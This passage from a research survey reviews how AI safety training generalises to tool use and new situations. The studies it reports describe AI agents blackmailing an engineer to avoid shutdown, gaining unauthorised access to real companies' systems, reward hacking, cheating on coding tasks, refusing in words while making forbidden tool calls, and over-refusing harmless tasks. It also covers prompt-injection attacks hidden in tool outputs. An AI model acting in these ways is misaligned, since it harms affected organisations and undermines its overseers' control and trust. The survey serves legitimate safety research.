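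Weaker activation also predicted unsafe calls in all five models. When one prompt led to an unsafe call and another did not, the first had the weaker activation 76% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

To test whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, the researchers restored it to its level on the matching chat prompt. This stopped 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen3, 34% in Command R and 90% in Gemma. In most of these cases, the model made no tool call at all rather than a safe one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

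Strengthening the signal further had a similar drawback. In Qwen3, the strongest setting that still gave coherent output reduced unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful prompts, but it also reduced tool use on benign prompts from 66% to 48%. A mild setting worked better in Mistral, where unsafe calls fell from 27% to 17% and tool use on benign prompts stayed the same. No setting removed nearly all unsafe calls without blocking much of the useful work or garbling the output.

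The direction is also an unreliable measure of refusal in some of the models. Removing it should make a model refuse less. Command R's refusals in chat did fall, from 68% to 33%, but Qwen3's rose from 78% to 94%, and Gemma's also rose.

The direction therefore partly explains whether a model acts, but explains little about whether its actions are safe. If giving chat refusals more weight mainly strengthens this direction, the assistant may use its tools less for everything without learning which uses are harmful.

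### Refusing in words while making the call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) had earlier measured a narrower failure in six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They gave the models tools in every run and counted the runs in which a model refused the request in its final text but had attempted a forbidden tool call.

Cartagena and Teixeira's measure can miss failures that the later divergence measure catches. For example, a model that refuses a request in chat but agrees to it and carries it out when it has tools counts toward divergence, but not toward their measure, because its text and action match. A model that never refuses would get a perfect score of zero on their measure, so they treat the rate of forbidden calls as the main indicator of safety.

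Across 17,420 runs, all six models sometimes refused in words while making a forbidden tool call. Even when the system prompt told them to check that each action was authorized, this happened 219 times in about 4,500 runs with forbidden requests. The worst case was GPT-5.2 with a system prompt that encouraged tool use. In 211 of the 266 runs where it refused in words, it also attempted a forbidden call.

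Much of the difference between models came from how readily they used tools. With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls 11% to 24% of the time.

Some failures happened even though the model had recognized the danger. Cartagena and Teixeira used keywords to sort the unsafe runs roughly by type. By this count, Claude identified the request as an attack in its written reasoning but went ahead anyway in 222 of its 254 unsafe runs. In a run outside this count, Claude called the prompt a jailbreak attempt, then reasoned that the tools' own access controls would decide whether to allow the action. Training a model to recognize harmful requests more reliably would not necessarily prevent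 such failures.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that models refused in text while making prohibited tool calls. Safety also depends on the software framework that connects a model to its tools. In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three frameworks and found that attacks hidden in files, emails and web pages succeeded 40.0% to 48.6% of the time, depending on the framework. "Tool use" is therefore a poor choice of group for group DRO, because the same model can be less safe in one framework than in another.

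### Refusals learned in chat and safety learned with tools

The refusal training in *Before Retrieval Begins* gives a cleaner test of transfer, because its 80 refusals and 80 ordinary answers contain no tools. The researchers tested seven open models on 296 other harmful requests, each with a web address the model could fetch. The table covers the three models that kept using the tool normally on harmless requests, and shows how the training changed the share of harmful requests on which they fetched the page.

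| Model | Harmful requests with a fetch, before training | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | −19.6 points |
| Hermes-3 | 84.5% | −54.8 points |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | −61.5 points |

These models still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The other four gave no clear result. Two stopped fetching pages even for harmless requests, one fetched them less often, and one produced repeated, broken tool calls. The researchers trained each model only once. The tool could only read web pages, so the results may not hold for tools that send messages or move money.

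Refusals can therefore carry over from chat to tool use without any tool-use examples in training. Giving the 80 refusals more weight might strengthen this effect in some models, but in others it might stop useful tool calls. The training loss would not reveal this problem because the training set contains no tool use.

Training on agentic tasks avoids this problem. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) further trained four models that already had safety training on tasks with tools, scoring safety and helpfulness separately. Later training for helpfulness removed only 16% of the safety gains. The researchers had expected a dramatic loss, as in earlier work on chat.

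Safety examples that use one kind of tool can also make agents safer with others. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up several defenses using 55 tasks involving files, then tested them on eight other domains, including databases, online shops and a discussion site. Attacks on the unmodified agents succeeded 41.0% to 63.4% of the time, depending on the model. One of the defenses, MAGE, lowered this to between 15.9% and 33.6%. The paper's own method, ReDiR, did better than MAGE in nearly every combination of model and domain.

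Reweighting becomes useful once the data contain such tasks. Developers can give rare tools more weight, or adjust the balance between safe behavior and useful work. That balance remains difficult to get right. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested agents on 2,787 groups of related tasks, and no agent consistently completed authorized work while blocking hidden harm.

### Stakes that developers cannot rehearse

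Developers can collect more examples of tool use, but they cannot let a model make thousands of decisions with catastrophic consequences and correct the bad ones afterward. The training data therefore lacks real examples of the most dangerous situations. Reweighting cannot supply them, so safety in these situations has to come from generalization.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, RiskAverseOOD, to study a text-only version of this problem. The benchmark comes from a proposal to make AI systems risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. An AI system with the wrong goals might then prefer to cooperate with people for a modest, fairly certain payment rather than rebel for a small chance of vast resources.

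Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, explain the degree of risk aversion that the benchmark aims for. It assigns each amount of money $x$, in dollars, the value

$$u(x)=-e^{-0.01x}$$

and the model should choose the option with the highest expected value of $u$. A 50% chance of $100 is then worth as much as a certain $38. The model should still accept good bets. A 75% chance of $600 is worth about $138, so it should prefer this to a certain $5. Because $u$ never rises above zero, larger prizes soon add almost nothing. Replacing the $600 with any sum, however large, raises the value of the bet to at most $139.

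Zhang and colleagues trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested them on gambles with astronomical prizes, up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Each test question has a "cooperate" option, with a high chance of a moderate prize, and a "rebel" option, with a lower chance of a far larger one. The results are for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Training on low-stakes gambles | Chose to cooperate at astronomical stakes |
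|---|---|
| none | about 2% |
| supervised fine-tuning | 70% |
| fine-tuning with tied options | 70% |
| DPO | 52% |
| activation steering | 39% |

Supervised fine-tuning used 1,000 worked answers. The version with ties replaced 300 of the questions with ones that had two or three equally good options. DPO used 600 pairs of answers. Activation steering adds a fixed direction to the model's activations while it runs, without changing its parameters.

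None of these methods relies on reweighting, yet the models applied much of what they had learned far outside the range of their training data. Training on the same narrow range of stakes can also generalize very differently depending on the method. Even the best models chose to rebel about a third of the time, which is far too often for a safeguard against catastrophe.

The training format limits this generalization too. Dhoot and colleagues trained four newer models on a description of a risk-averse character instead of worked gambles. They used self-distillation, as in the work on languages, with the description as the teacher's extra text. The 960 training situations were open-ended, and none used the benchmark's format of two options with numerical probabilities.

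Four variants of the benchmark then required the model to make the decision within a larger piece of work, act through a tool call, interpret words such as "likely" instead of numbers, or divide a budget freely. On the two Qwen models, the best of 12 versions of the character chose the intended action 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for methods trained on the benchmark's own format. On the two Gemma models, the benchmark-trained methods did as well or better. Reporting the best of 12 versions also makes character training look somewhat stronger than a version chosen in advance would.

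Without the fixed options, models trained on the benchmark format often still answered in their training template and put the whole budget on the gamble. Reweighting the training questions could hardly have fixed this, since they all share that format. Describing what kind of agent the model is worked better than giving it rules for particular situations. This fits the finding in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* that explanations of values generalize better than rules or demonstrations. But character training also unintentionally made all four models favor immediate rewards more.

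All these gambles are hypothetical, so a larger prize changes only a number in the prompt. A model might choose differently if it believed the consequences were real. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) used bets that had consequences for the computing hardware available to an AI system or for the system's own behavior. Some models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi, became more cautious when they decided on behalf of an AI system. The experiment could not establish whether they believed the consequences were real.

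### Real systems that looked like a simulation

Models can practice dangerous tasks safely only in simulations, and they may come to expect that such tasks are simulated. Anthropic described an example in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

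The models misjudged the situation in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence that the system was real was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. In reruns, it accessed the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit instruction reduced it to zero.

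Anthropic did not find a definite cause. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one is usually right. This may bias the model toward the same conclusion when it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model correctly identified a website or application as fake and used that to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior.

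That is one episode in 4,000, and reweighting could make such episodes count more. If training penalizes reckless behavior in them, a larger weight could teach the model to behave carefully even in simulations, and this might carry over to real systems. But reweighting cannot add an episode in which the prompt describes a simulation and the system is real, so training would never test whether the model can tell the difference.

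A different weighting might have helped in training Mythos 5. Anthropic had early versions of environments with impossible tasks, in which the model earns a reward only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without, then released the one without, which employees found more usable. Leaving the environments out gave them a weight of zero, and Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

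In a later experiment, it resumed training from an earlier stage of Mythos 5 with a broader set of such environments. An automated grader scored how far the model twisted evidence or rules to justify its actions, from 1 to 10 (worst). The average was about 5.2 at the earlier stage, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 after training with the additional environments. Because the set was broader, the experiment doesn't show how much the early versions alone would have lowered the score.

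Removing training environments with flawed scoring may also matter. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how training tasks are scored, which researchers call reward hacking. In a simulated security exercise, this variant attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested did. Giving flawed environments a weight of zero could prevent some of this behavior, but developers have to find the flaws first.

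Testing newer models has the same limit as training them. In a simulated exercise modeled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had correctly stated that the environment was fake. The lower rates are encouraging, but the exercise cannot measure how often either model would mistake a real system for a simulation.

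## Data augmentation and wider training environments

Reweighting cannot add a situation that is missing from the training data, but developers can often create examples of it. Data augmentation creates new training examples, usually by altering existing ones in ways that leave the right answer known. For the assistant, developers might add descriptions of a browser and an email tool to the harmful English requests in their safety data.

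### How altered examples enlarge the support

Suppose a transformation turns an input $x$ into $\tilde x$ with probability $P_A(\tilde x|x)$. Training then minimizes the average loss on the altered inputs, with the original answers:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim P_A(\cdot|x)}\big[\ell(f(\tilde x),y)\big]$$

The model now learns from a new distribution, with density

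$$\tilde p(\tilde x,y)=\int P_A(\tilde x|x)\,p(x,y)\,dx$$

Unlike a reweighted density, the augmented density can be positive at an input $\tilde x$ where the original was zero, as long as augmentation can turn some training input into $\tilde x$. If none of the harmful requests originally came with tools, the developers can attach tools to a random half of them. Training then penalizes an assistant that refuses in plain chat but sends a fraudulent email when it has tools.

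The formula keeps the answer $y$, so the developers must know that the transformation leaves the right answer unchanged. An assistant should decline a request to commit fraud whether or not it has a browser. But if a user asks about today's weather in Kano, an assistant without tools should say it cannot look it up, while one with a browser should look it up. Developers who attached tools to every conversation and kept the old answers would train the assistant not to use its tools. Translating a request into Hausa also changes the answer, but in a known way, because the refusal must also be in Hausa. The multilingual templates of Neuwinger and colleagues are augmentation of this kind.

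Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, put reweighting and augmentation into one formula. They describe each example by its attributes, such as an object's shape and color, and assume that only the mix of attributes changes between training and use. The process that turns a combination of attributes $a$ into an image stays the same. A developer with a good imitation of that process, $\hat p(x|a)$, can produce any combination, including ones missing from the data:

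$$p_{\text{aug}}=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{reweight}}+\alpha\,\hat p(x|a)\,p(a)$$

Here $p_{\text{reweight}}$ is the reweighted training data, $p(a)$ is the mix of attributes the developer wants, and $\alpha$ is the share of synthetic examples. Suppose the safety data contain no Hausa, the developer wants half of the requests to be in Hausa, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The reweighted data then contain no Hausa requests, so all of the Hausa requests are synthetic, and they make up 5% of the training data.

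### Evidence from image classifiers

In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) tested whether covering a wider range of inputs in the training data matters more than adding more examples. They used an image generator that turns each point in an abstract space into a realistic picture. In one test, they drew the training pictures from half of a sphere in that space and the test pictures from the same half-sphere rotated by some angle. A 45-degree rotation puts a quarter of the test region outside the training region, although the pictures look much the same to a person.

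Accuracy fell steadily as the angle grew. Doubling the number of training pictures made almost no difference, which shows that the drop did not happen merely because the model had seen too few examples of the familiar kind. Training on pictures from the whole space removed the drop entirely, but this result is less informative because the whole space includes the test region and so leaves no new situations.

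Friedman and Chowers also tried RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen standard alterations to the training pictures. In a related test, it raised the accuracy of every model they tried and slowed the decline, but accuracy still dropped by around 10% on the shifted pictures. They suggest that the alterations widened the support of the training data enough to cover part of the shift.

Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods on three kinds of shift, training more than 85,000 models. In a spurious correlation, an attribute such as color correlates with the right answer in training but not in use. In low-data drift, some values of an attribute are rare in training. In an unseen data shift, some values are missing from training. For the first two shifts, the training data included at least a few examples that broke the correlation or showed the rare values, so only the unseen data shift went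 outside the support of the training data.

One method augments the training data with a second network that has learned to change one attribute of a picture and leave the rest alone. This method worked best against spurious correlations. Pretraining worked best against low-data drift, while pretraining and a standard set of simple alterations to the pictures did best on unseen data. No method was best on every dataset.

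The right alterations also depended on the task. Random color changes were essential on two datasets of simple three-dimensional objects but lowered accuracy on images of cells from different hospitals. Hospitals can stain their samples differently, and the random changes apparently did not match those differences well.

For tests on unseen values of an attribute, Wiles and colleagues require that the training data include at least two other values. A model trained on red and blue squares can learn that color does not determine shape, and may then classify green squares correctly, but a model trained only on red shapes has no evidence of this. Safety data made up entirely of chat without tools has the same limitation, because it covers only one setting and the setting should not affect whether the model helps with a fraud.

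*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to several shifts at once, with 26 methods and more than 100,000 models. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The researchers built shifts into the controlled datasets, and the real-world datasets contain wildlife photos, satellite images and tissue samples.

| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
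|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Group DRO | 63.3 | 81.2 | 48.2 | 64.4 |
| Augmentation (average of four methods) | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| A different network (vision transformer) | 49.6 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 70.9 |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that simple augmentation performs best overall on both synthetic and real-world data. Their table supports this for the controlled datasets, but on real-world data augmentation did worse than ordinary training when models were trained from scratch. With pretraining, augmentation gained almost seven points, but changing the network gained more. Augmentation also raised accuracy when there was no shift, so some of its advantage comes from better learning in general.

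In these tests, a method that helped with one shift tended to help with others. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) reports a less regular pattern. PixMix, which blends other images into each training image, cut the error on corrupted versions of a small-image dataset from 30.5% to 10.6%. On OfficeHome, which tests models on images from new domains, it lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 63.7%. Another method, DeepAug, lowered the error on corrupted versions of the large ImageNet dataset from 69.4% to 56.7% but slightly raised the error on corrupted versions of the small-image dataset.

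Their explanation is that useful augmentations produce many images very close to the original. Keeping the loss low on all of these, they prove, also keeps it low when the model's parameters change slightly, and this leads to a bound on the loss in new situations. But the bound contains the term

$$\sup_A\,\big|P(A)-T(A)\big|$$

where $P$ is the original training distribution, $T$ is the distribution in use and $A$ ranges over all events. If the two have no situations in common, this term equals 1, which is already the highest possible error rate. The theory therefore explains robustness to small changes better than it explains success in entirely new situations.

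### The gap in Claude 4's safety training

Language models are a harder case, because simple edits like recoloring an image can't turn a chat request into a realistic week of office work. Developers have to write or simulate the new situations, or hope that the old training carries over. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind that hope, that training generalizes to new situations and that it generalizes to new scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools.

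In 2025, Anthropic reported that leading models, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for this behavior. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, other training might have caused it, or the safety training might not have covered such situations, leaving the model to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

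Kutasov and colleagues concluded that a gap in the safety training data was largely responsible for the blackmail. The vast majority of the safety data for Claude 4 was ordinary chat, without any tool use. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but the blackmail scenario gives the model an email account and a goal. The researchers think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was tied to the Claude character.

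Harmful behavior kept falling during reinforcement learning, even in a model without any of the new training, so the safety training itself is unlikely to have rewarded blackmail. This is weaker evidence about other kinds of training, such as coding, because these runs used only environments meant to make the model harmless.

### Scenarios close to the test, and advice that was not

Kutasov and colleagues first tried an obvious remedy. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the AI did not act unethically. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

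| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 22% |
| scenarios like the test, safe responses | 30 million | 15% |
| the same kind of scenarios, better reasoning in the responses | about 29 million | about 3% |
| a larger set with better reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The 15% is surprisingly high. Every training example showed an AI declining an opportunity very similar to those in the test, but the model still took about two-thirds as many as before.

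To get better responses, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to be transparent and leave important decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The new responses more often discussed why the unethical option would be wrong, whereas the original ones often just ignored it.

The advice data are much less like the test, because the AI neither faces the dilemma nor takes any action. Instead, a user describes a dilemma, such as whether to let a power grid's automated defenses act without human approval, and the assistant helps the user think it through. Training on them nevertheless matched the result of training on near-test data 28 times the size, and the resulting model also had the best overall misbehavior score in a broader automated assessment.

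Training on scenarios close to the test can also remove a warning sign without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in quite different situations. In the experiments, too, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehavior in the broader assessment.

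### New contexts and better responses

These experiments changed both the situations in the training data and the quality of the responses, and the quality of the responses seems to have mattered more. When the new situations resembled the test scenarios, adding them with plain safe responses lowered misbehavior by 7 percentage points, and improving the responses lowered it by another 12.

The difference is larger for the advice data. Claude drafted each response, then rewrote it while consulting the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, only 3 percentage points less than with no added data. When a different step was left out, in which Claude improved the users' questions, the model misbehaved 2% of the time, which is within the margin of error of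 the full method's rate.

Filtering is a form of reweighting that gives rejected examples a weight of zero. When the researchers kept only transcripts with safe actions, they got the 15% in the table. Selecting transcripts by the score of the model that Anthropic used to judge responses in training did worse. A filter can only choose among responses that the model already writes, whereas the rewriting step produced new ones.

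The lack of tools in the safety data was probably not the whole problem, since 3 million tokens of conversation without tool use solved it. The old data probably also lacked examples of careful reasoning about conflicts between a goal and a rule, and this reasoning carried over from chat to action.

### Unused tools, documents and stories

The experiment closest to augmentation in the mathematical sense modified Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments for harmlessness, most of which paired a harmful request with a short system prompt or none. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied and complex system prompts but left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, so declining was still the right answer.

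Models trained on a mix that included these altered environments improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Kutasov and colleagues call the reduction in misbehavior substantial in their introduction, but in their detailed results they call the improvement small but significant. Because the system prompts changed at the same time, the experiment does not show how much the tools contributed. The tools were also never useful, so they could not give the models practice with what tools return, such as a web page with hidden instructions.

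They also trained models on documents instead of conversations. Some were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution. Others were fictional stories about AIs that behave well, often including the character's reasons. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of these documents, with an emphasis on stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than the 22% above because these models had only a little general chat training after pretraining, and because the figure covers only blackmail.

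Documents like these change what the model expects of an AI character before fine-tuning begins. They contain no harmful request for the model to refuse, so they do not add the missing situation to the safety data. In terms of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' analysis, they may improve the part of the starting point that fine-tuning leaves unchanged. Models trained with the new documents kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

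Kutasov and colleagues list several limits. The tests cover a few specific scenarios, and the broader assessment covers a finite set of failures, so a rate of zero does not rule out harmful actions in other situations. Most experiments used small and medium-sized Anthropic models, trained with the company's own systems and constitution. They do not fully understand why the documents work better than the same information in chat form. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments reward cheating.

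Later events support the first of these warnings. Anthropic has used the methods since Claude Opus 4.5, yet newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, gained unauthorized access to real systems in the incidents described above. Those incidents involved no threat of shutdown and no opportunity for blackmail.

### Training on multistep tool use

Developers can also train on agentic tasks directly. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, using a method called MOSAIC. The training tasks come from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some tasks are harmful, some are harmless, and some can be finished either safely or unsafely. In some tasks, an attacker has hidden instructions in a tool's output.

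At each step, the model writes a plan and can then write a separate safety check, for example on whether an action is irreversible. It then calls a tool, gives a final answer or refuses. Refusing is a tool call that ends the task, so the model learns to refuse the same way it learns any other action.

During training, the model attempts each task four times. A second language model acts as a judge, comparing every pair of attempts and picking the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns one point for each win and half a point for each tie. The reward also favors correct formatting and penalizes long-windedness. Because the judge compares whole attempts, it can rank an agent that refuses immediately above one that follows a hidden instruction for several steps before stopping, even if neither completes the harmful task.

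The tests used other tools, tasks and kinds of attack. The table shows results before and after training for three small open models. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model gets further with harmful tasks. The last column covers attacks that place malicious instructions in the user's prompt.

| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Successful attacks |
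|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% |

Qwen2.5 became clearly safer with unfamiliar tools. Phi-4 had refused many harmless tasks, and training made it more useful but somewhat less safe. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as correcting each model's main weakness. The training may also pull different models toward a similar balance between caution and usefulness, which would make a very cautious model less safe. In a separate test, the rate at which Qwen2.5 leaked private information fell from 32% to 26%, and Phi-4's fell from 38% to 32%.

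As with the advice data, adding the right situations was not enough to get the best result, because the form of the training also mattered. When Qwen2.5 trained on the same tasks without the separate safety check, it refused only 59% of harmful tasks, fewer than before training, though its harm score still improved, to 0.12. When the judge scored each attempt separately instead of comparing pairs, the model refused 79% and had a harm score of 0.14.

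### Do developers have to foresee every situation?

Augmentation extends the support of the training data only to situations its designers think of, which is a common objection to it. Someone has to decide to add Hausa, browsers or hidden instructions, and the most dangerous situations may be ones that nobody thought of.

The advice data weaken the objection as it applies to behavior, because training on them improved behavior in situations quite unlike those in the data. But Kutasov and colleagues knew about the blackmail problem when they designed the data, and they steered the scenarios toward the principles at stake. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test from another company, OpenAI.

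Researchers wrote realistic conversations meant to bring out 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields from medicine to law, with criteria for a good response to each. They then replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared it with a model trained with the same amount of computing power on the standard data alone. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on 3. It was also less deceptive when using tools, although the added data did not train good behavior in tool use.

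In a stricter version, all of the added conversations were about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, where the only way to pass is to cheat, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1. This improvement did not require anyone to anticipate coding tasks, but a model that scores 0.40 still cheats often.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the contexts helped without the trait rewards. They trained another model on the same conversations from all 12 fields but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model showed no significant gain on any of 10 representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits gained significantly on 7. The new conversations alone had no measurable effect, much as unrewritten advice had little effect in Anthropic's experiment.

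Greater caution explains some of the improvement. The new model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only prompts that both models answered. The gains were smaller, averaging 3.6 points, on evaluations built from real users' conversations, so results on artificial tests may overstate the benefit in real use.

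In both companies' experiments, the designers had to anticipate the kinds of failure, but not the situations in which they would occur. Jagadeesh and colleagues drew their traits from well-known concerns about AI, including deception and the pursuit of power, and many of their evaluations measure the same concerns. A kind of failure that nobody has described might be missing from both the training criteria and the tests.

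Results in situations close to the training data also may not predict results in more distant ones. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model without safety training on examples that followed a written constitution. The model became safer even on categories of harm removed from the training data. But when they compared constitutions based on different ethical views, the ranking could change as the tests moved further from the training data. If developers pick the version that does best on familiar cases, it may therefore not be the best one in situations they didn't foresee.

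## Invariance methods

In data augmentation, developers decide which changes to an input should not change the right answer. Invariance methods try to learn this by comparing several training environments, such as data from different hospitals, countries or years. They assume that if a feature has the same relation to the right answer in every training environment, it will keep that relation in new ones.

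Suppose an assistant's safety data come from two sources. Harmful requests lead to refusals in both, while rude requests lead to refusals 90% of the time in one and 60% in the other. A model trained on the pooled data may use rudeness as a shortcut. An invariance method penalizes this shortcut because the link between rudeness and refusal differs between the sources, which pushes the model toward relying on the content of the request.

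### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this bet into a training objective, IRM. They divide a model into a representation $\Phi$, which computes features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. They look for a representation on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment. Solving this directly is hard, so in the practical version $\Phi$ produces the model's whole output, $w$ is just the number 1, and a penalty measures how far that is from the best choice:

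$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The gradient measures how quickly the loss would change if all the model's outputs became slightly larger or smaller. The penalty is positive if such a change would lower the loss in at least one environment.

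Their best-known experiment uses handwritten digits colored red or green. The model has to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. Color matches the label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

A model that uses only color is right 85% of the time on the pooled training data, so ordinary training selects it over one that uses only shape. It fits the pooled data best when it makes each prediction with 85% confidence, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. Scaling its outputs down would lower the loss in the first environment, and scaling them up would lower it in the second. The gradient with respect to this scale has a size of about 0.087 in both. A model that uses only shape, with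 75% confidence, has the right confidence in both environments, so its penalty is zero. Summed over the two environments, the color model's loss is 0.85 and the shape model's is 1.12. Once $\lambda$ is above about 19, the penalty makes the shape model the better of the two.

The table shows the reported accuracies in percent.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
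| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on gray images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Ideal shape model | 75 | 75 |

IRM performs almost as well as a model given no color information, although its training data doesn't identify color as misleading. But every combination of digit, color and label in the test environment also occurs in training, so the experiment tests IRM on a severe subpopulation shift rather than on new situations. In the colored digits of Fang and colleagues, by contrast, green and blue were missing from the training data. A developer who knew which images had mismatched colors could reproduce the test mix by giving those images a weight of 6 and the others a weight of about 0.12, whereas IRM only requires knowing which environment each image came from.

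In a dialogue at the end of the paper, Arjovsky and colleagues concede that without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a model to generalize outside the combined support of its training environments. They hope that a simple rule that holds in each environment will also hold in regions that none of the environments covers.

### Risk extrapolation

Group DRO guards only against mixtures of its groups, so if the groups are the two training environments, it prepares the model for colors that match between 80% and 90% of the time. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, extend this range by allowing negative weights. For $m$ environments with losses $R_e$, their objective is

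$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\sum_{e}\lambda_e R_e=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e+\lambda_{\min}\sum_e R_e$$

With $\lambda_{\min}=0$ this is group DRO. A negative $\lambda_{\min}$ continues past the training environments in the directions in which they already differ.

In the colored digits example, the color model's error is 20% in the first environment and 10% in the second, while the shape model's is 25% in both. Group DRO compares the highest errors, 20% and 25%, and selects the color model. With $\lambda_{\min}=-7$, the worst case gives the environment with the higher error a weight of 8 and the other a weight of −7. The color model's error is then $8\times20\%-7\times10\%=90\%$, and the shape model's is still 25%. The same weights turn the two training environments exactly into the test environment, because $8\times80\%-7\times90\%=10\%$. The shape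 model has the lower worst-case error for any $\lambda_{\min}$ below −0.5.

In practice, Krueger and colleagues found it simpler and more stable to penalize differences in loss directly:

$$\min_f\;\sum_e R_e+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)$$

On the colored digits, this variance penalty, V-REx, reached 68.7% accuracy in the test environment. The version with negative weights reached 66.1%, and Group DRO reached 22.3%.

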